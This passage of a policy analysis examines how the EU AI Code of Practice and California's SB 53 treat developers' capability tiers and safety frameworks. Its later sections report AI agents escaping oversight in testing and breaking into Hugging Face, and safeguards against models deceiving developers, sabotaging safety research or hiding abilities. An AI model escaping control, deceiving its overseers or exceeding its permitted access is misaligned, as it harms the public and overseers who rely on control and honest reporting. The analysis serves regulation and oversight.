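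Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta called the Code too restrictive and refused to sign any of it. TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories included no Chinese companies, and the current list includes no well-known Chinese developers. The Code's tiers therefore cover most of the leading American laboratories but not Meta or DeepSeek.

### What a signature is worth

Signing the Code is optional, but a provider that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

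The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But it gives providers less protection than an official technical standard, which carries a presumption that those who follow it comply with the Act. The Code's objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory could in theory carry out every measure and still break the law, although the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company for following a code it had endorsed.

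The think tank interface (2025) argues that the Code matters more than earlier promises, such as those companies made in Seoul, because it is connected to the Act. This argument holds for the duty to manage risk, but it holds less well for tiers, because Article 55 of the Act doesn't mention them. Meta could therefore try to comply without defining any.

### From framework to release

A company that signs the Code starts by writing a safety framework that describes its tiers, the safeguards each tier would require, and when the company expects its models to exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

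The next step is to identify the risks. Every signatory has to consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

It must also look for others, such as risks to infrastructure or democratic processes.

For each risk, the signatory gathers outside evidence, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word, and the chapter gives "moderate" and "critical" as acceptable examples.

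The signatory then applies its tiers and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. This commitment covers the model's development and the signatory's own use of it, as well as its release. Here the Code goes further than the Act does on the natural reading of the Act's exclusion for research and testing.

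A signatory must at least protect its models from theft by insiders or by a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. It can strengthen security in stages as a model becomes more capable.

By the time it releases the model, the signatory must give the AI Office a report that justifies its decision to go ahead and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report must include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. If the AI Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still give its reasons for going ahead by the time of release. For its most capable models, the signatory must update the report at least every six months, unless the models haven't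 changed or it is about to replace them.

The public gets much less information. A signatory only has to publish summaries of its framework and reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive commercial information from them.

### What a tier must contain

Measure 4.1 of the chapter contains the rules on tiers. For each of the four compulsory risks, a signatory must define tiers that:

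- describe what a model can do
- are measurable
- include at least one tier that the model has not reached

A tier must be based on a model's capabilities, but it can also take account of the model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures. A tier defined only by a threshold of 10^27 training operations, or €1 billion of expected damage a year, would not qualify.

A signatory can use criteria other than tiers only for risks outside the four the Code specifies, and only if tiers don't suit the risk. For a privacy risk, it might set a limit on how often the model reveals personal data from its training text.

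The measure doesn't specify how many tiers a company needs. One per risk would satisfy the wording as long as the model stayed below it, and a company whose model reached that tier would have to define a higher one. Companies therefore have to plan at least one tier ahead, but they don't have to define a tier at which development stops. When a model reaches a tier, the company applies the safeguards it chose for that tier.

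The signatory must also justify how its tiers keep each risk, and all the risks together, at an acceptable level. Its decision must include a safety margin in case the model improves after the tests, the tests fail to bring out everything it can do, or users get round the safeguards.

The tiers must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company can meet that definition by following best practice, meaning the methods that providers of these models accept as best at the time. The few companies the chapter covers therefore help set the standard by which the AI Office will judge them. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser warned about this problem in small industries.

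| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Which models owe the stricter duties | The Act, with some discretion for the Commission |
| Which risks always need tiers | The Code |
| What the tiers measure | The Code, which requires capabilities |
| How many tiers there are and where they begin | The signatory |
| What safeguards each tier requires | The signatory, above a minimum for security |
| Whether the justification is good enough | The signatory first, then the AI Office |

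The Code also reduces some duties under conditions it sets itself. A signatory has fewer duties for a new model if the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than one that has already been through the full process, and the company foresees no new way for it to cause harm. The company can then skip the six-monthly updates and the public summary of its report, and it doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can also serve as the comparison, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Smaller companies can write less detailed reports. Companies don't have to protect a model from theft if the model is less capable than one anyone can download.

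The Act's upper tier is therefore less uniform than it appears in the statute, but these reductions remove only particular duties and do not move any model out of that tier.

### Two tiers for cyber risk

An invented signatory defines these tiers for cyberattacks.

| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete at least half of 40 hacking tasks that each take a professional up to a day | Filters on requests and answers, monitoring for misuse |
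| 2 | Break into at least 25% of 20 well-defended simulated networks without human help | Tier 1 safeguards, access for vetted customers only, protection against state hackers |

Its new model completes 31 of the 40 tasks, so it has reached Tier 1. It breaks into 3 of the 20 networks, or 15%, which is below the threshold for Tier 2.

The company still has to add a safety margin. Its previous model's success rate rose 1.8-fold within six months of release because users gave it better tools, and the same improvement would take the new model to 27%. Twenty networks is also a small sample, and three successes in 20 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The company therefore can't be confident that the model will stay below Tier 2, and it decides that the risk would be unacceptable with only the Tier 1 safeguards.

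The company applies the Tier 2 safeguards, hires testers to try to get round them, and repeats the assessment. The testers fail, so the company releases the model to vetted customers. If the model had initially broken into 30% of the networks, it would have reached Tier 2 outright, and the company would also have had to define a Tier 3.

Suppose a rival has an identical model and test results but starts its Tier 2 at 50%. Its adjusted figure of 27% is well below that, so it releases the model to everyone with only the Tier 1 safeguards. Both companies have defined measurable tiers based on capabilities, added a margin and followed the sequence. The Code contains no figure for deciding which company is right, so the AI Office would have to decide whether the rival's justification for 50% was good enough.

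### How tiers changed between drafts

According to Lexis+, a draft of the Code from before May 2025 asked providers to separate risks into acceptable and unacceptable tiers and to define criteria for when safeguards had made a risk acceptable. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote a template framework based on the third draft. In it, a developer names an "unacceptable systemic risk tier" for each risk, meaning a level that would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. The template's example for cyber risk is a model that can carry out sophisticated attacks autonomously.

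The final Code does not require a tier with that label. A signatory defines its tiers by what the model can do, and decides separately whether the risk is acceptable, taking its safeguards into account. METR (2025) updated the template in August to match the Code, adding a section for estimates of when models will reach higher tiers, but cautions that the template may not fully meet the Code's requirements.

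The final version describes risk more accurately, since the same hacking ability can be tolerable in a closely monitored product and intolerable in a model that anyone can download. But the earlier wording made frameworks easier to read, because an outsider could look up the level at which a developer would refuse to go ahead without safeguards. Under the final text, the outsider must infer that level from the tiers, safeguards and justification, and may have only a summary of each.

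### The case for flexible tiers

The Code requires tests that are at least "state of the art", so the requirement rises as methods improve, without amendments to the text. If the Code had instead fixed Tier 2 at 25% of a particular set of networks in 2025, developers might by now have trained their models on similar networks, or researchers might have found a better test. The Code also gives credit to a company that can show equal or better safety by a more efficient method.

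Companies choose their own tiers, but according to CSET they must define them beforehand, so that they can't adjust their risk tolerance just before deployment, when they have a model ready to sell.

This is largely right for a company's first framework, because the four-week deadline runs from the notification to the Commission. That notification can come before training begins, so the company may have to commit itself months before it knows its test results. The protection is weaker after that, because a signatory can update its framework at any time, provided it records what it changed and why and gets the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The rules therefore allow a company to raise a tier from 25% to 50% a month before a release, although having to explain the change would be embarrassing.

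The required forecasts are useful even if developers define their tiers differently. If three companies all expect to reach their next biological tier within a year, the AI Office knows what to prepare for.

### Developers choosing their own tolerance for risk

Critics object that the developer decides how much danger the public should accept. Ansari reports the scholar Carey's view that the Act delegates critical decisions about defining risk to private companies. The Code requires companies to explain those decisions but still lets them decide.

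Koessler and colleagues describe a different way to divide the work. Someone first sets a limit on the risk itself, then analysts model how harm could happen and work out which capabilities would push the risk over that limit. Those capabilities become the tiers. US nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similar way to decide which safety measures are adequate.

Suppose a regulator decided that a model may contribute to no more than one major cyberattack every 20 years. If 50 criminal groups a year seriously tried to use the model for such an attack, each could have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Developers would then test for the level of ability at which the chance exceeded 1 in 1,000 and start their tiers there. The accuracy of the calculation depends on the guess of 50 groups, but two companies with the same evidence would end up with similar tiers.

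The Code requires most of these steps, but not the first. No public authority sets the limit, so one company can accept a risk of one attack every 20 years and another a risk of one every two years. There was good reason to leave a numerical limit out of the Code, because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. But that unreliability is at least as good a reason for a rough public limit with a wide margin as for letting companies set their own.

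In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces and that companies' definitions are hard to compare. Deciding what "safe" means or when to stop testing is a choice rather than a technical finding, and she writes that providers don't have to disclose it as one. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without telling companies which to make.

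Signatories must explain to the AI Office how they decided to go ahead, and keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessments in case it asks, so her point about disclosure is too strong for them. Her point about comparison is better. If one company counts break-ins to simulated networks and another counts newly discovered software flaws, the AI Office can't easily tell which has the stricter tier, and the public usually can't tell at all.

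### What the AI Office did in 2026

The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the Code. Its meeting on 17 July 2026 produced what may be the first public limit on companies' tolerance for risk. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office will allow marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances, and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. These clauses generally let a developer judge a model by the danger it adds beyond what other models already make possible.

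The restriction matters because these clauses could make the tiers ineffective. If a careless company released a model that can break into 40% of well-defended networks, the hypothetical signatory could argue that its own model, at 27%, adds almost no risk and needs no special safeguards. If every developer reasoned this way, the least careful company would set the level of protection for all of them. The argument is sometimes right, because restricting a model achieves little when criminals can download a better one. An exception with a high standard of proof therefore seems sensible.

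Participants at the same meeting discussed how data on real-world use could complement tests before release (CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*). Such data could show whether a company's tiers were realistic. If a Tier 1 model was used in attacks that the company had expected only from Tier 2 models, the company would have to reconsider the tier or the test.

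In July, OpenAI publicly explained how its safety and security work matches the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The explanation helps readers check that each required step has a counterpart in OpenAI's policy, but it is the company's own account and can't establish that the tiers are strict enough.

The AI Office has been more specific about who in a company is responsible for risk than about the tiers companies set. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on responsibility inside companies and includes a detailed checklist. The Code itself already presumes that a signatory complies with this commitment if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or product development. Measure 4.1 contains no similar presumption, and there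 appears to be no public guidance on how high a cyber or biological tier may be.

The first formal requests for information, in August, followed the same pattern. Mondaq's list of their safety topics doesn't include tiers. It does include outside evaluation, which is easier for a new regulator to ask about because a company either gave evaluators access or didn't. To challenge a tier, the AI Office would need to argue that 50% was too high and defend a lower figure, probably against a company with far more test data. The office can run its own evaluations if a company's answers are insufficient, but Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which would give officials better evidence about the models, though they would still need to decide how much risk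 the tiers should allow.

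## When a law binds developers to their own ladders

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow whatever safety framework it publishes, and the state can fine a developer that doesn't. Tiers that a company first adopted voluntarily can therefore become enforceable. The company still decides what to commit to, and no state office reviews its tiers.

### The ladders in late 2026

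OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical, for each of several dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", each for a particular danger, and strengthens security and release conditions when a model reaches one.

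Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to satisfy SB 53, and said that its separate Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. That policy was built around AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 is built on regular risk reports and published roadmaps for safety work, but Anthropic still tests models against capability thresholds. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that neither model had crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

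All three companies base their levels on what a model can do rather than on compute or money, so a model can reach a higher level without changing its developer's legal tier in the United States.

### Three ways to connect a law to a ladder

A legislature can decide which developers need a ladder and let them define the levels. It can also set minimum requirements for the levels, such as being measurable. Or it can write the levels itself, in which case a developer's own ladder matters legally only where another law makes it binding.

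| Connection | Instruments | Who decides where the levels begin |
|---|---|---|
| The law sets the entrance and the developer sets the levels | California SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and probably Illinois SB 315 | The developer |
| The law also sets minimum features | The FRONTIER Act, through federal regulations; the EU Act and its Code of Practice, for companies that signed the Code | The developer, within the minimum |
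| The law sets the levels | The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, the Romney group's 2024 licensing framework and the EU Act's rules on uses | The legislature or a regulator |

California's vetoed SB 1047 belongs in the top row because developers would have written their own safety protocols. But it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so following a weak protocol would not have been enough to comply. Executive Order 14110 fits none of the rows because it required reports to the government but no framework.

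None of the enacted laws on frontier models sets the levels itself.

### SB 53's framework clause

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), as enacted, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must apply to all the developer's frontier models and describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. One is how it defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". Another is how it applies safeguards when its tests show that a model has those capabilities.

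The word "may" makes tiers optional, so a company with a single threshold for each danger would satisfy the clause. The clause also doesn't require the threshold to be measurable. A company could write that it restricts a model when its experts conclude that the model substantially increases the risk of a biological attack, and an outsider couldn't tell when a model had reached that threshold.

The law still sets minimum requirements for a developer's framework. The state can fine a large developer that doesn't publish a "compliant document", so a framework that left out thresholds or covered only some of the company's frontier models would break the law.

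Failing to follow the framework is a violation even if nobody is hurt. The law separately forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and in good faith, but that defence doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could still be fined.

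A developer can change its framework at any time without approval, and has 30 days to publish and justify a material change. So it could drop a safeguard on 1 March, release a model without it on 2 March and tell the public on 31 March.

It is unclear whether a developer could legally follow a secretly amended version of its framework. The penalty clause refers to a developer's "own" framework and doesn't specify that the published version applies until the company replaces it. The developer would argue that it had followed its framework as amended. The Attorney General could reply that the law requires developers to publish the framework they comply with, so a secret amendment shouldn't excuse a breach of the published version. Legislators could settle the question by making changes take effect only on publication.

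### The federal minimum

The FRONTIER Act copies much of California's clause, including the duty to comply and the 30 days to justify a material change. But the U.S. House text would also require the Under Secretary of Commerce to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and to review them every year.

The regulations could require every threshold to be measurable, or require at least two thresholds for each danger. It is less clear whether they could set the thresholds. If Commerce required every company to restrict a model that broke into 25% of a specified set of networks, it could call that a minimum requirement, but the law would then be setting the threshold. Companies would probably object that the bill refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer", which suggests that Congress meant developers to choose them.

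The bill's list of subjects also lacks California's separate item on applying safeguards in response to test results, although a later item refers to "such mitigation" as if that item were there. This is probably a drafting slip that the regulations could correct.

Enforcement would be stronger than under California's SB 53. The outside auditor's yearly report would have to describe any material departure from the framework and the company's reasons for it, and the company would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days. The bill also includes daily fines, which aren't in SB 53, and a month-long breach could cost $30 million. Federal and participating state attorneys general could also ask a court to order compliance.

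For the very largest developers, a licensed verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report this within seven days. Commerce would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a reason to be demanding, but under the bill a person injured in a catastrophe could recover damages from a verifier only by proving wilful misconduct.

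### One model on its way up

An invented California developer with $2 billion in annual revenue starts a training run planned to use 1.5 × 10^26 operations. That makes it a large frontier developer from the start of the run. Its ladder for biological risk has three levels:

- At Level 1, the model gives novices little more help than a textbook, and the company monitors its use.
- At Level 2, the model doubles the share of novices who can plan a dangerous procedure. The company adds filters and protects the model's files against criminal groups.
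- At Level 3, the model helps specialists design a new pathogen. The company restricts it to vetted laboratories, protects it against state hackers and requires the board's approval for internal use.

The model is at Level 1 after pre-training, and reinforcement learning takes it to Level 2 before release. Some months later, engineers connect it to laboratory software and find that it has reached Level 3. The table shows its developer's main duties in California.

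| Duty under SB 53 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the framework's safeguards | Monitoring | Monitoring, filters and stronger security | Vetted users, the strongest security and board approval |
| Publish a transparency report | With each new or substantially modified model | Same | Same |
| Report critical safety incidents | Normally within 15 days | Same | Same |
| Summarise risks from internal use for the state | Normally every three months | Same | Same |
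| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | Same | Same |

Only the top row changes, and only because the company wrote those safeguards into its framework. If the company had promised only monitoring at Level 3, SB 53 would require nothing more. The transparency report must also summarise the company's risk assessment results, so readers should be able to see that the model is dangerous even if the law adds no duties in response.

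The FRONTIER Act also would not move the company to another tier when the model reached Level 3. The Secretary of Commerce's emergency powers would not depend on the company's levels. But an emergency order could allow the model to stay in use on condition that the company adopted safeguards the federal government set for that model.

#### A dangerous model below 10^26

The same company trains a second model with 6 × 10^25 operations. Better methods make it as capable as the first, and it also reaches Level 3.

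SB 53 doesn't require the company's framework to cover this model, because the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The company also doesn't need to publish a transparency report on the model, and the law only encourages the company to report incidents involving smaller models.

The company could voluntarily extend its ladder to smaller models, but the Attorney General might not be able to enforce that promise, because SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and defines those as risks from frontier models. A court could still find the promise enforceable, since the law requires courts to interpret it liberally and penalises a company for breaking its framework, with no explicit exception for parts that go beyond the legal minimum.

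Employees are more clearly protected, because the whistleblower rules cover catastrophic risks from any foundation model at a frontier developer, whatever the model's size. The company could not legally retaliate against a safety researcher who warned the Attorney General about the second model.

If the second model instead belonged to a company that had never started training a model above 10^26, none of SB 53's duties would apply to that company. The EU would normally still classify the model as having systemic risk, because 6 × 10^25 is above the EU's threshold.

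### OpenAI's disputed promise

The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the company's first to reach High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

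The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring them as soon as a model reached High for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

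OpenAI's reading doesn't fully settle the matter, because the company also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the framework's wording was unambiguous.

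The timing of the clarification is awkward for OpenAI because, if it added a new condition, the company amended its framework while releasing the model that needed the amendment. If the clarification in the report was only an explanation of what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had nothing to change. SB 53 has no test for distinguishing a clarification from a material modification.

The Attorney General's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No public case under SB 53 appears to have followed, and there is no public finding that OpenAI or any other developer has breached a framework. Still, the dispute made OpenAI explain publicly how it interpreted its promise. The Midas Project could have made the same complaint before 2026, but OpenAI's answer would have had no legal consequences.

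### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy two weeks later. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

SB 53 gave the state no way to prevent this. Even if the policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, the company could have removed the pledge by publishing the new text with a justification. And because Anthropic had published a separate document to comply with SB 53, the pledge probably wasn't legally binding.

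The separation has a reasonable purpose, since a company may want to try ambitious commitments without risking a fine each time one proves unworkable. But it also means that the most demanding promises can be in the document the state can't enforce. Anyone judging whether SB 53 makes a company's ladder binding needs to check which document the company has designated for compliance with the law.

There is no good evidence that SB 53 caused the rewrite. The reported reason was competition, which would have existed without the law.

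### GPT-6 Astra reaches the top level

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top of its own ladder. It had said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that level for Astra, and Reuters reported that it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet strengthened controls. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the designation but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

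This is the best evidence that a company will apply its ladder when doing so is to its disadvantage. OpenAI's legal tier stayed the same, and calling the model High would have drawn less attention. But the designation came weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when regulators and the public were watching the company closely, so it is hard to know how much SB 53 contributed. The rule against false statements may have helped a little, since a company that believed its model was Critical but published a lower level would risk a fine.

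OpenAI went from its first High model in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in about seven months, and its framework has no higher level. SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to add one, but the EU Code, which OpenAI signed, does. The company should now have to describe what a model beyond Critical could do and how the company would respond. This is a practical advantage of setting minimum features for developers' frameworks.

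### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

The state's two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Neither claim depends on SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could use it to argue that OpenAI broke SB 53, but press accounts of the complaint don't mention such an argument.

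The state chose a law with much smaller fines than SB 53. It is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. Under SB 53, 80 separate breaches of a framework could bring fines of up to $80 million.

But the state would first have to show that each incident broke a specific promise in OpenAI's framework. The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53's penalty clause lacks. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 doesn't rule this out, because it states that its duties add to those under other laws and don't limit existing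 remedies.

The suit also claims that OpenAI's safety promises may have been deceptive. Bonta alleges that the company told the public its testing was under strict control and constant oversight while missing signs that agents had escaped (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If that argument succeeds, companies could be liable for safety promises outside their SB 53 frameworks, including those in voluntary policies. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the claims.

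Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order rather than fines. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties.

Bonta had announced a formal investigation of the break-in in September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a broader effort to monitor AI companies' compliance with California law, so an SB 53 case remains possible. The framework clause could matter more in such a case than the duty to report incidents. A break-in that hurts nobody usually isn't reportable, but large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight.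 If a company promised isolated test environments in its framework and didn't provide them, it could have broken the law without having a reportable incident.

Some of the people closest to the law now want it strengthened. SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, considers it a mistake that the law didn't cover the break-in, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

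### Do enforceable promises make ladders credible?

Supporters of SB 53's approach argue that a voluntary ladder is easiest to abandon when it matters most, just before a valuable release. A legal duty makes that harder because employees can report a breach, outsiders can compare the company's conduct with a fixed text, and the law forbids the company to lie about any difference. Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions, since they have much of the expertise, while giving the government power to check their claims. The approach should also produce evidence that legislators can use to write better laws.

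The fine alone is too small to deter developers from breaking their promises. If a promised safeguard would delay a model by a month, and the model would earn $5 million a day, the developer would lose $150 million in sales by keeping its promise. The fine for breaking it might be $1 million in California, or $30 million under the FRONTIER Act's daily fines. The bigger deterrents are probably embarrassment, the loss of customers and the possibility of a court order. Making the promise enforceable can strengthen all three, because an accusation of breaking it becomes more serious.

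The opposing argument is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called OpenAI's alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He said a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it until the company changes it.

Vagueness also helps companies, because a vague framework is harder to enforce than a careful one. Two developers might each have a model that completes 23 of 50 difficult hacking tasks. One has promised to restrict any model that completes 20, while the other has promised "safeguards appropriate to the risk". If both release their models to everyone with only basic filters, the Attorney General could prove the first developer's breach from its own test results, but would need experts to argue about what safeguards were appropriate for the second.

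The evidence for this effect is so far at most suggestive. OpenAI benefited from ambiguous wording in February, but it had written the framework before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's separate compliance document shows that companies think about which promises to make binding, but not that they have weakened any. To test the claim properly, researchers would need to compare successive versions of several companies' frameworks and check whether measurable commitments had disappeared.

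SB 53 probably makes companies more likely to keep their promises, but it does little to make those promises demanding. A duty to comply can lead companies to promise less, unless someone also checks the quality of their frameworks. A yearly compliance audit like the one the FRONTIER Act proposes would catch more broken promises, but it would also give companies another reason to write promises that are easy to keep.

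Requiring at least that levels be measurable would remove most of the advantage of writing them vaguely, but it wouldn't stop a company from setting a measurable level too high. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed verifiers to prevent that, and only for the very largest developers. A smaller developer could still comply in full with a precise, well-audited and very permissive ladder.
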